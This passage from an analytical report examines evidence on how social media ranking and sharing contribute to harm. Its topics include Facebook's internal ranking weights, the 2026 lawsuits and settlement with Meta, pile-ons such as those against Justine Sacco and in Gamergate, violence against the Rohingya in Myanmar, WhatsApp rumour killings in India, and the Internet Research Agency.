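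Staff also found that some of the company's safeguards barely worked. When Facebook's software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's score. An average post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion, which was enough to put them at the top of the feed even after halving. This is an extreme case of the weakness that Li and Gao identify in weighted sums, where enough of one reaction can outweigh everything else.

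Employees suggested several fixes. Some of the most effective would have stopped awarding points for predicted "downstream" interactions, the comments and shares a post would collect as one person after another reshared it.

| Proposal | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Reduce the downstream points for civic and health posts | Adopted it in spring 2020, after early tests showed less false content spreading |
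| Reduce them for other posts too | Zuckerberg declined in April 2020 to launch it if it materially reduced MSI |
| Count "angry" and some other reactions as one like or as nothing | Dropped the plan in 2019; cut "angry" to zero in September 2020 |
| Remove the "angry" button | Kept the button |
| Stop counting one-character comments, each worth 15 likes | Adopted it during the 2020 changes |
| Cap the weight on live video, which could reach 600 | Capped it at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 |

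Some of the refusals had reasons other than engagement. Some employees pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts that provoke it may be essential to a protest movement against a corrupt government. Others were uneasy about the company ranking one emotion above another, and a staff member wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution" had won. The records show more clearly that engagement was a factor in the decision on reshares. Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing the changes, wrote after briefing Zuckerberg that he was open to testing a broader version but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

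The documents are most informative about September 2020, when Facebook stopped counting "angry" reactions in its ranking. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active on Facebook. Years of worry about lost engagement had been unnecessary, at least for this change. The company adjusted several other signals in the same period, including raising the weight of "love" and "sad" from one and a half likes to two, so the "angry" change may not explain all of the improvement.

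### The companies' replies

Facebook's first defence was that the leaks were selective. Haugen chose which documents to copy and reporters chose which to quote, so a worried memo was more likely to be published than one reporting that all was well. In a company of tens of thousands, an internal post may also represent only one employee's opinion. Zuckerberg added in October 2021 that a company indifferent to harm would not have paid for the research. These are fair reasons not to treat the documents as a sample of everything Facebook knew, and firms that never study their products do avoid this kind of embarrassment. But selective leaking does not disprove the decisions and test results that the documents record.

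The company also argued that its internal surveys could not show causation. One much-quoted slide from 2019 stated that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. People can also be wrong about what affects them. These objections are reasonable, and outside research on teenagers' mental health has the same difficulty with self-reports. The objection to the surveys is weaker when applied to the ranking changes, because engineers altered the software and compared what people saw.

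The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended Facebook by noting that "love" carried the same weight as "angry" and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often. Merrill and Oremus give weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. At five points for each emoji, anger would supply less than 2% of the points from those three. Angry reactions therefore had little effect on how most posts ranked. But Facebook ranks each post separately, and angry reactions were concentrated on a small group of political and health posts, where they could make a large difference. Even there, comments and reshares, at up to 30 points each, probably mattered more.

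Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then running Facebook's global affairs, argued in *You and the Algorithm* in March 2021 that software and users shape a feed together. He said people choose their friends, pages and groups, and the ranking responds to what they do with posts. They can also hide posts, unfollow people or switch to a chronological feed. He also said Facebook had no commercial reason to promote outrage, because advertisers dislike appearing beside it and users who have a bad time eventually leave. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, told The Wall Street Journal that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

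Clegg was right that users' choices matter. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users sorted themselves by party even without ranking. But in September 2020 Facebook changed what people saw by altering its ranking weights, without asking them to choose different friends or pages. Reshares also bring in posts from people users never chose to follow. Stone responded to the claim that a ranking change created political division, but did not say whether it made existing divisions worse. Clegg's point about advertisers shows that Facebook had something to lose from outrage in the long run, but the documents show that in the short run its executives judged ranking changes largely by their effect on interactions.

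### The Los Angeles verdict

Facebook's parent company, which took the name Meta in October 2021, already had a long history in court by then. Its best-known penalty, $5 billion to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019, was for mishandling users' personal data. Privacy cases like this don't address whether feeds harm the people who read them. The main cases of 2026 were about platform design, and the plaintiffs mostly argued about how much time young people spend on the platforms.

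On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as KGM and her lawyers called Kaley, said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 and became addicted, which worsened her mental health problems. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications, according to *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled before the trial. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, then another $3 million in punitive damages.

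Jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was, more likely than not, a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems, which in California means a contribution that is more than trivial. A factor can be substantial even if other causes are larger. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said it was closer to television than to social media, and that she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos. The jury could accept much of this and still find against both companies.

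A verdict like this settles a dispute about one person. It can't show how often the same features harm other users, or whether they help some of them, because nobody compared Kaley with a similar girl who didn't have those features. The case is a bellwether, a trial that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth, but other plaintiffs would still have to prove their own injuries.

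We can also learn very little about amplification from the verdict. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post, so the court told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw. They could consider an endless feed, but not whether it was full of hostility. Their finding covered the platforms' design or operation and did not separate the effect of the recommender system from that of autoplay or notifications.

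Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies' requests for a new trial in early June. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Throughout the trial, their lawyers had questioned whether the evidence covered matters that Section 230 protects. If an appeal court agreed with them, it could overturn the verdict without deciding whether the platforms had hurt Kaley.

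### New Mexico's findings about recommendations

A case in New Mexico dealt more directly with recommender systems. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about its platforms' risks and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. On 24 March, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury counted 75,000 violations on the first claim at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The total therefore reflects the extent of the deception, not the number of children injured.

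Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim himself on 6 August. His ruling for New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), quotes internal documents about how Instagram recommended accounts. Staff tested the system in June 2019 and found that it recommended more children's accounts to people who followed such accounts. According to the same document, 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse, belonged to teenagers. In a 2020 internal chat, an employee wrote that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

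For comparison with the 26%, about 16% of Instagram's monthly users in New Mexico in March 2024 were aged 13 to 17, according to figures in the same judgment. If the proportion was similar elsewhere in 2019, the system was recommending teenagers to dangerous adults more often than a random selection would have. That comparison is rough, and the 80% comes from a chat message whose basis the ruling does not explain. Even so, the mechanism is plausible, because software that predicts which accounts a person will respond to cannot distinguish dangerous responses from harmless ones unless somebody builds in a check.

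Biedscheid went further than the Los Angeles jury by making a finding about a population. He concluded that problematic social media use was one cause of a mental health crisis among young people in New Mexico and that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the nuisance. He accepted that genes, family, poverty and violence also affect mental health. His evidence included warnings from the US Surgeon General, testimony from psychiatrists, and Meta's own research. In a 2022 presentation, for instance, Meta staff reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users behaved in ways they associated with problematic use. Many researchers who study teenagers and social media still leave the question open, whereas a judge has to reach a decision on the evidence the two sides bring.

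Meta must pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, MLex (2026) reports. According to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, Judge Biedscheid limited under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, and required warnings on the platforms. He set no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

### The settlement with 47 states

On 18 August, a federal trial opened in Oakland, California. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing features that made children use its platforms compulsively and of hiding the risks. They also accused it of illegally collecting data on children under 13. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying when Meta settled on 26 August. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had also been due to testify.

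Meta's $17 billion settlement covers the District of Columbia, three territories and every state except New Mexico, Texas and Florida. Meta's own figure of $18 billion apparently includes a separate award for Texas, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the day the parties announced it.

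The California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out most of the changes to Facebook and Instagram for users under 18:

- a daily limit of two hours, which only a parent can lift
- a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours
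- no cosmetic surgery filters
- the option of a feed without personalised ranking
- a faster system for reporting harmful content, with answers to 90% of reports within six hours
- checks to identify users under 18 and remove those under 13
- an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff and data.

Meta will also hide counts of likes and reactions by default. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's office, also lists enforced pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and after 60 and 90 minutes in total. Teenagers will see prompts offering to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed. Parents will be able to turn off either feature for them, according to EPIC, an American privacy group.

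These terms restrict how long teenagers can use the platforms much more than how the platforms rank posts. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) points out that a teenager who ignores the prompts will still have a personalised feed, and that the settlement does nothing about endless scrolling. The auditor's recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, outside researchers may never learn whether the changes worked.

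Only about $12 billion of the money is certain. The other $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent restrictions and comparable payments, through settlements, new laws or their own decision. If they do, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and its night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The arrangement reflects a difficulty for any company that makes its product less absorbing, since teenagers can spend the extra hour on a competitor's app. It also gives the states a reason to pursue Meta's rivals.

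Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. A settlement shows that both sides preferred its terms to the risk of a verdict. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, quotes an estimate that the four states wanted roughly $200 billion. Ignoring legal costs and the fact that Meta will pay over ten years, avoiding even a 6% chance of losing that much would be worth $12 billion. The full $17 billion is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. A company could rationally accept those terms while believing it would probably win, and the states could accept them while believing Meta had done far more damage.

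The settlement did not end the claims by individuals and school districts. Euronews' *Social media on trial again* (2026) reports that Meta and Snap were before another jury by 28 October, in a case where the plaintiffs again blamed features such as endless scrolling for keeping them hooked.

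## Case reports of online mobs and communal violence

Journalists and human rights investigators were documenting how large numbers of users turned on one person or one minority long before juries heard about the harms of endless scrolling. Their reports follow single events from the first post to the lost job or the burned village, and they are the best evidence of how a mob forms. Several of the events took place on services that did not rank their feeds, which helps separate the effects of ranking from those of sharing.

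### Justine Sacco's tweet

On 20 December 2013 Justine Sacco, who ran corporate communications for the American internet company IAC, was waiting at Heathrow Airport for a flight to Cape Town. She tweeted, "Going to Africa. Hope I don't get AIDS. Just kidding. I'm white!" She had 170 followers, and her 11-hour flight had no Wi-Fi, according to Ragan's *What PR pros owe Justine Sacco*.

The journalist Jon Ronson's *How One Stupid Tweet Blew Up Justine Sacco's Life* gives the fullest account of what happened next. Somebody sent the tweet to Sam Biddle, the editor of a technology blog, who retweeted it to his 15,000 followers and wrote a post about it. Thousands condemned Sacco, and many demanded that IAC fire her, which it later did. When they realised she was on a plane and didn't know, they began to enjoy the wait. According to KASU's (2017) report of a talk by Ronson, they used the hashtag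 #HasJustineLandedYet and shared a flight tracker with a countdown clock. By the time she landed, she was Twitter's top trending topic. The first text on her phone was from someone she hadn't spoken to since school, saying how sorry they were.

Ronson told Michigan Public (2015) that Sacco had been trying to mock privileged people by talking like them, and wasn't very good at it. Some trolls sent her rape and death threats, but he thought blaming trolls was too easy, because most of those who joined in were ordinary users who believed they were opposing racism.

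Twitter's timeline was still chronological when Sacco's joke spread in 2013. Retweets and a blogger with a large audience did most of the spreading. But software chose the trending topics, which showed the hashtag to people who followed nobody involved. The case is therefore good evidence that a mob can form without a ranked feed, but weaker evidence that one can form without any algorithmic promotion.

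### Gamergate

The worst of the attack on Sacco was over in days, but Gamergate went on for months, and some participants planned their actions. In August 2014 a former boyfriend of the game developer Zoë Quinn published a long account of their relationship. Readers took it as proof that Quinn had slept with a journalist, Nathan Grayson, in return for a good review, although Grayson had never reviewed Quinn's game. Users of the anonymous message board 4chan spread Quinn's private details and discussed how to keep up the pressure.

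The campaign soon targeted other people. Anita Sarkeesian, who made videos criticising how games portray women, and the developer Brianna Wu both left their homes after receiving threats. In October, Sarkeesian cancelled a talk at Utah State University because an anonymous email had threatened a massacre and state law prevented the police from keeping guns out of the hall.

Supporters said they were campaigning for better ethics in games journalism, and some of them probably meant it. Newsweek asked the analytics firm Brandwatch to count tweets that used the campaign's hashtag in September and most of October. Brandwatch found 10,400 addressed to Quinn, the developer, and 732 to Grayson, the journalist whose ethics were supposedly the issue. The count includes polite messages, so it measures attention rather than abuse.

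Some Gamergate participants coordinated on message boards and in chat rooms, while others came across the hashtag and joined in because they were annoyed about something. Quinn could not tell the two groups apart, and blocking accounts one at a time was little help against either.

### How small acts add up

If 20,000 people each spend half a minute telling a stranger that her joke was racist, she receives nearly 170 hours of condemnation and her employer sees a crisis. Yet each of them could defend the message as fair comment. A judge passes one sentence and can weigh it against the offence, but in a pile-on nobody sets the total punishment, most people don't know how large it has become, and nobody has the authority to stop it.

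Two Stanford psychologists, Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin, studied how online outrage looks to bystanders. They showed people offensive social media posts followed by angry replies, and varied the number of replies. According to Stanford News (2018), people found a single rebuke legitimate and even admirable, but many rebukes together made them sympathise with the offender. Sawaoka said in *When moral outrage goes viral, it can come across as bullying* (2018): "A collection of individually praiseworthy actions may cumulatively result in an unjust outcome." The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Outrage Can Backfire When It Goes Viral* says the paper reports six studies with more than 3,300 participants, including 397 in the first. Ten angry replies produced more sympathy than two, even when the researchers described the offender as a white supremacist. Participants who had to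 write an angry reply of their own did not show this effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How viral outrage can backfire*.

Pile-ons often persist even when bystanders feel sorry for the victim, and other experiments suggest why. Sawaoka and Monin ran seven more studies with 3,406 participants, which the British Psychological Society summarised. As the outrage grew, people felt more sympathy and thought the reaction excessive, but they also came to see condemning the offender as normal. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, a 2017 set of experiments, found that people feel more punitive when they believe others share their disapproval. A growing crowd may therefore attract some people and repel others, who mostly stay silent. Sacco got much of her public sympathy in 2015, after Ronson's article.

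*Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) examined 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions over three years and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than those who stayed anonymous. Commenters chose whether to give their names, so the comparison can't show that using a real name makes people more aggressive. But the finding fits the idea that many participants are proud of what they write better than the common explanation that people are cruel online because they hide behind false names. It also weakens the case for banning anonymity to end pile-ons.

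### Do likes teach people to be outraged?

Sacco's critics got likes and retweets. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether such rewards lead people to express more outrage later. They trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then ran it over 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half, who were less political, about an airline that had dragged a passenger off a plane.

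When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. This estimate accounts for how much the user normally tweeted, how many followers they had and how well their other tweets did. The effect is small, since someone who would otherwise have sent ten outraged tweets would send about a quarter of a tweet more. Brady and his co-authors argue that it could add up across a network, and that politicians and other prominent users sometimes get far more than double their usual response. The effect was also weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, possibly because they had already learned what their followers liked.

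These records can't prove that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes for everyone. The odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each round among participants whose network had looked calm. For those who had seen a mostly outraged network, the odds of choosing outrage started at nearly 5 to 1 and rose by about 4% a round.

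People can therefore learn to express outrage from rewards and from watching others. But the researchers told participants to pursue likes and decided which tweets would earn them, so the experiments don't show how strong these effects are in ordinary use. The experiments also measured what people posted, not how they felt. Both kinds of learning can happen without a ranked feed, but ranking determines how many people see a post, and so how many can like it. Brady and colleagues infer from this that a platform could unintentionally influence its users' moral behaviour, though they did not test this by varying the ranking.

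### #MeToo

Outrage can also be useful because it motivates people to punish wrongdoing and act together, and a rule that stopped pile-ons could protect people who deserve exposure. #MeToo is a prominent example. The activist Tarana Burke had used the phrase since 2006 to support survivors of sexual violence. On 5 October 2017, The New York Times published allegations of sexual harassment against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Ten days later, the actor Alyssa Milano used Twitter to ask women who had been sexually harassed or assaulted to reply "me too". Facebook said that 4.7 million people joined the conversation on its platform within 24 hours. A year later, The New York Times counted about 200 prominent men who had lost their jobs after public allegations.

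#MeToo spread by the same means as the attack on Sacco, with large numbers of short posts that people copied from each other. The main difference is in what each new post added. Everybody could read Sacco's joke, so the ten-thousandth reply told nobody anything new about it and only increased the punishment. A powerful man's victims often do not know about each other, and when the second and third come forward, they supply evidence that the first could not. Millions of posts also showed how common harassment was, even when they named nobody.

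The defence is weaker for unchecked accusations on social media. Reporters had spent months checking the allegations against Weinstein, but people who spread an accusation online can't easily tell whether anyone has checked it. #MeToo still shows that a platform can't identify a harmful mob from the volume and anger of its posts, because a justified campaign may look the same.

### Facebook comes to Myanmar

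The violence in Myanmar was on a much larger scale, and the army carried out most of it. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked government forces, soldiers began what they called "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. They killed thousands of people and burned hundreds of villages, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

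Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes how Facebook became Myanmar's main source of news. The army ruled the country until 2011 and censored everything people published. About 2% of the population had a mobile phone connection in 2011, compared with 93% in 2017. Phones usually came with the Facebook app installed, and shopkeepers often set up a profile for the buyer. From 2016, Facebook and a state telecoms agency let people use a text-only version of the site without paying for data. Facebook had about 10 million users in Myanmar in 2016 and 20 million by 2018. The government made official announcements on Facebook, which encouraged people to trust what they read there.

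In one sense, this quickly fulfilled the promise of a voice for everyone after decades of censorship. One person who gained a voice was U Wirathu, a Buddhist monk who preached that Muslims were taking over the country. He told BuzzFeed in 2016 that he had always written books and given sermons, but that without the internet "not many people would know my opinion and messages like now".

In July 2014 Wirathu shared a false report that two Muslim teashop owners in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. In four days of rioting, mobs killed two people and injured at least 14. The authorities blocked Facebook in the city, reportedly after failing to reach anyone at the company.

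Facebook was badly prepared to moderate posts in Myanmar. In mid-2014 its one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country worked in Dublin. Amnesty International cites an investigation that found only five Burmese speakers covering 18 million users in April 2018. That June, the company said it had added "dozens more" over two years. Victoire Rio, who worked for a technology centre in Myanmar, recalled Facebook staff telling her in 2017 that they reviewed reported posts in six hours on average. She and her colleagues tested this and found that most of the reports that got an answer took more than 48 hours. One Rohingya man said he had reported posts more than 100 times since 2014 without result.

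### Who blamed the ranking?

In 2018, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar called the role of social media "significant", described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, and judged the company's response slow and ineffective. Its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further that March, when Time reported him as saying that social media had played a "determining role". The mission's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018) linked several viral posts to particular acts of violence. But the mission also asked for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled. It did not examine ranking, and Chris Sidoti, one of its three members, later told Amnesty International that it had no information about how the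 algorithms worked.

The non-profit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) wrote the second report at Facebook's request. BSR concluded that a minority of users were trying to use the platform to incite violence, and that people did not fully understand how posts relate to harm offline. Facebook (2018) published the report and accepted its finding that the company had not done enough to prevent such incitement.

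Amnesty International went much further. It argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya, and that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses and owed the survivors compensation. It had something the UN mission lacked, the documents that Frances Haugen had copied. Its main evidence about ranking and recommendations was:

- **Stickers, 2014.** After the Mandalay riots, Facebook released "flower speech" stickers that people could post under hateful messages to promote peace. Activists came to believe that the software counted the stickers as engagement and showed the messages to more people.
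- **What people saw, 2017.** An aid worker who received death threats on Facebook remembered that the most hateful comments appeared first and that nobody calling for peace was visible in the news feed.
- **How propagandists wrote.** Rio found that accounts apparently linked to the army and to Buddhist nationalists used sensational headlines and asked for likes and shares, apparently to get more distribution in the feed.
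- **A video of Wirathu, 2020.** Facebook's staff found that more than 70% of its views had come from the software that picks the next video and plays it automatically.

The Wirathu figure is the only one of these that measures amplification. It is strong evidence that Facebook's software could promote incitement in Myanmar, even from a man the company had banned two years earlier, but it concerns one video, three years after the massacres. The evidence from 2017 is testimony, which is believable because angry reactions already carried extra weight in the ranking that year. The 2018 ranking change came too late to have contributed to the attacks. Nobody has compared what people in Myanmar saw in 2017 with what a chronological feed would have shown them.

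It is also hard to say how much Facebook contributed overall. The state had been stripping the Rohingya of their rights since the 1960s, and the UN mission concluded that the army had orchestrated even civilians' part in the attacks. Soldiers under orders did not need Facebook to direct them. Rio thinks that nobody can easily tie the events of 2017 to particular posts, but that years of propaganda on Facebook helped make the public overwhelmingly supportive of the army. That seems the most defensible claim. It rests on access to Facebook, slow moderation and organised propaganda, and ranking probably made all of this worse by an unknown amount.

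### The lawsuits

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in the United States and Britain in December 2021. In the American case, the plaintiffs argued that Facebook's recommendation algorithms made it a defective product. Meta replied that the plaintiffs had shown no causal link between the army's use of Facebook and the 2012 attack that harmed one plaintiff's father, according to MediaPost's *Judge Dismisses Complaint Against Facebook Over Rohingya Genocide*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline.

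Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026) reports that on 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. The court held that Section 230 protected Meta. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) explain that under the court's earlier decisions, promoting or demoting other people's posts by algorithm counts as publishing them, which the law protects. The judges also rejected an argument that they should apply the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent to Section 230. They were uneasy about the result, however. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) criticised them for raising the issue themselves in order to complain about it.

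The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. Both American courts stopped the case before trial, so neither tested whether the algorithms had contributed to the violence.

The International Court of Justice ruled on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court found decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocide. The Gambia brought the case, which concerned Myanmar's responsibility, not Meta's.

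### Killings in India after rumours on WhatsApp

In 2017 and 2018, WhatsApp, which Facebook has owned since 2014, had no ranked feed and did not suggest posts from strangers. Messages arrived in the order people sent them, from individual contacts or groups of up to 256 people.

In May 2017 crowds in the Indian state of Jharkhand killed seven men after rumours spread on WhatsApp that kidnappers were stealing children. The panic reached many other states over the following year. On 1 July 2018 villagers in Rainpada, in Maharashtra, beat five travelling strangers to death. One video that frightened people showed a man on a motorbike snatching a boy from the street. It came from a Pakistani child safety film, with the ending removed in which the rider brings the boy back. IndiaSpend, a data journalism site, counted 33 deaths in 69 mob attacks over such rumours between January 2017 and early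 July 2018.

WhatsApp responded that July by labelling forwarded messages and limiting forwarding to five chats at a time in India and 20 elsewhere. If every chat was a group of the maximum size, one person could still reach 1,280 people at once under the lower limit and 5,120 under the higher one. The company extended the limit of five worldwide in January 2019 and later said that forwarding had fallen by 25%. In April 2020 it restricted messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time. Melo and colleagues simulated the limit of five in 2019 using data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They concluded that the limit would slow the spread of messages considerably but would not stop the most contagious ones.

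The Indian killings show that mob violence does not require algorithmic ranking, since frightening stories forwarded by trusted senders were enough. Myanmar provides a second example, from the same period in which the news feed's role there is disputed. In September 2017 two chain letters spread through Facebook Messenger, which didn't rank messages either. One warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and the other warned Muslims about Buddhists. Activists later told Zuckerberg that the letters had led to at least three violent incidents.

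Ranking can make violence more likely even if mobs form without it. The Indian attacks and the Mandalay riots each grew out of a specific rumour that people acted on within days, and sharing spreads such rumours well. Ranking seems more likely to matter for the slower process in Myanmar, where people read hostile posts about a minority for years. The comparison with India provides little evidence about that process, because a child-kidnapping panic does not depend on years of propaganda.

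A list of killings also can't show how often rumours lead to violence. WhatsApp had more than 200 million users in India, and reporters investigated the villages where a mob attacked someone. Nobody counted the villages where people received the same video and deleted it, or where an elder told everyone to calm down. Accounts of pile-ons have the same bias, because magazines don't write about a cruel joke that only a few people criticise.

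It is just as difficult to know what would have happened without the technology. In August 2012, rumours that spread partly by ordinary text message led thousands of people from north-eastern India to flee Bangalore, so some of the later panics might have happened without WhatsApp. In October 2026, attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two Facebook clips appeared to show Rohingya youths challenging Malays to a fight. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) reports that police believe the clips triggered the attack, and that one man shown in them says somebody misused his photograph. The police may well be right, but the clips appeared during a campaign against refugees that had already lasted months, so an attack might have happened without them.

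Amnesty International cites a study of the 1994 Rwandan genocide that, unlike these reports, had a comparison group. The study compared villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting propaganda against the Tutsi minority with villages that could not. Killings were 65 to 77% higher in the villages with reception. The broadcasts reached listeners without share buttons or ranking algorithms. Economists have since used similar comparisons between places to study social media and hate crime.

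## Coordinated manipulation: takedown records and tests of its effect

Myanmar's army spread some of the propaganda against the Rohingya while hiding its role. In 2018 Facebook popularised a term for such behaviour, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which means accounts working together to mislead people about who runs them. The posts themselves can be true. A campaign group that asks members to share a video under their own names does not count, however closely it organises them.

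In August 2018, a year after the massacres began, Facebook removed 52 pages and 18 accounts connected to the army. Almost 12 million people followed them, in a country with about 20 million Facebook users. Some of the pages and accounts were openly military, including the commander-in-chief's, but others posed as independent sources of news and opinion. That October The New York Times reported that as many as 700 people had worked on the operation. They built audiences with pages about pop stars and models, then used those pages for propaganda. Nobody surveyed the followers before and after, so these figures cannot show how many people the army persuaded.

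### How false engagement misleads a ranking system

Fake accounts can also distort the ranking, because the software may count their likes and comments as real interest. Suppose 1,000 real people see a candidate's video and 20 of them like it, a rate of 2%. If 100 fake accounts also watch and like it, the software records 120 likes from 1,100 viewers, or nearly 11%, and may show the video to many more people.

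Platforms try to discount such accounts, so the effect depends on how many they miss. The new viewers are also real people, and if only 2% of them like the video, the software's estimate falls again. Bought engagement can therefore get a post shown to more people at first, but it can't easily keep dull material in front of them for long.

Most published figures about these campaigns describe reach, the number of people whose feeds contained a post. Only some of those people pay attention to it, and fewer change their minds. A post that appears in a million people's feeds changes 1,000 minds if one person in ten reads it and one reader in a hundred is persuaded. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make a similar distinction between receiving a message and accepting it.

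### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg owned by Yevgeniy Prigozhin, a businessman with close ties to the Russian government. Its staff posed as Americans online. In 2019 the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* concluded that the agency had acted at the Kremlin's direction to damage Hillary Clinton's chances in the presidential election and help Donald Trump. Most of the agency's material was about race, immigration and gun rights, not the candidates, and it targeted African-Americans more than any other group.

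The agency cost about $1.25 million a month to run. It relied much more on free posts than on advertisements, publishing about 61,500 posts on Facebook, 116,000 on Instagram and 10.4 million tweets. Early news reports concentrated on its Facebook and Instagram advertisements, but it spent only about $100,000 on these over two years, and roughly a quarter of them were never seen.

Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans came into contact with the agency's posts between 2015 and 2017. Users responded to its Facebook pages 76.5 million times, including 30.4 million shares. That total is less than 4% of the more than 2 billion times Americans on Facebook liked, posted, commented or shared about Trump and Clinton in the last month of the election campaign. The agency drew more responses on Instagram, 187 million, but the press paid less attention to its activity there.

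Facebook told the Senate Intelligence Committee that its software had sometimes recommended the agency's material to people who followed similar pages. Its answer did not include how much of the audience came this way.

Some of the agency's audience also attended events in person. In May 2016 the agency used one page to call a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and another to call Muslims and their supporters to the same place at the same time. The two groups shouted at each other while local news organisations covered it live. Promoting both events cost $200. Facebook found at least 130 events that the agency's pages had promoted, and 62,500 users said they would attend one, though not everyone who clicks "going" attends.

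### Did exposure on Twitter change votes?

The strongest test of the campaign's effect on voters covers only Twitter. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) used surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in April 2016 and just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these people followed and identified the Russian ones using data that Twitter had released.

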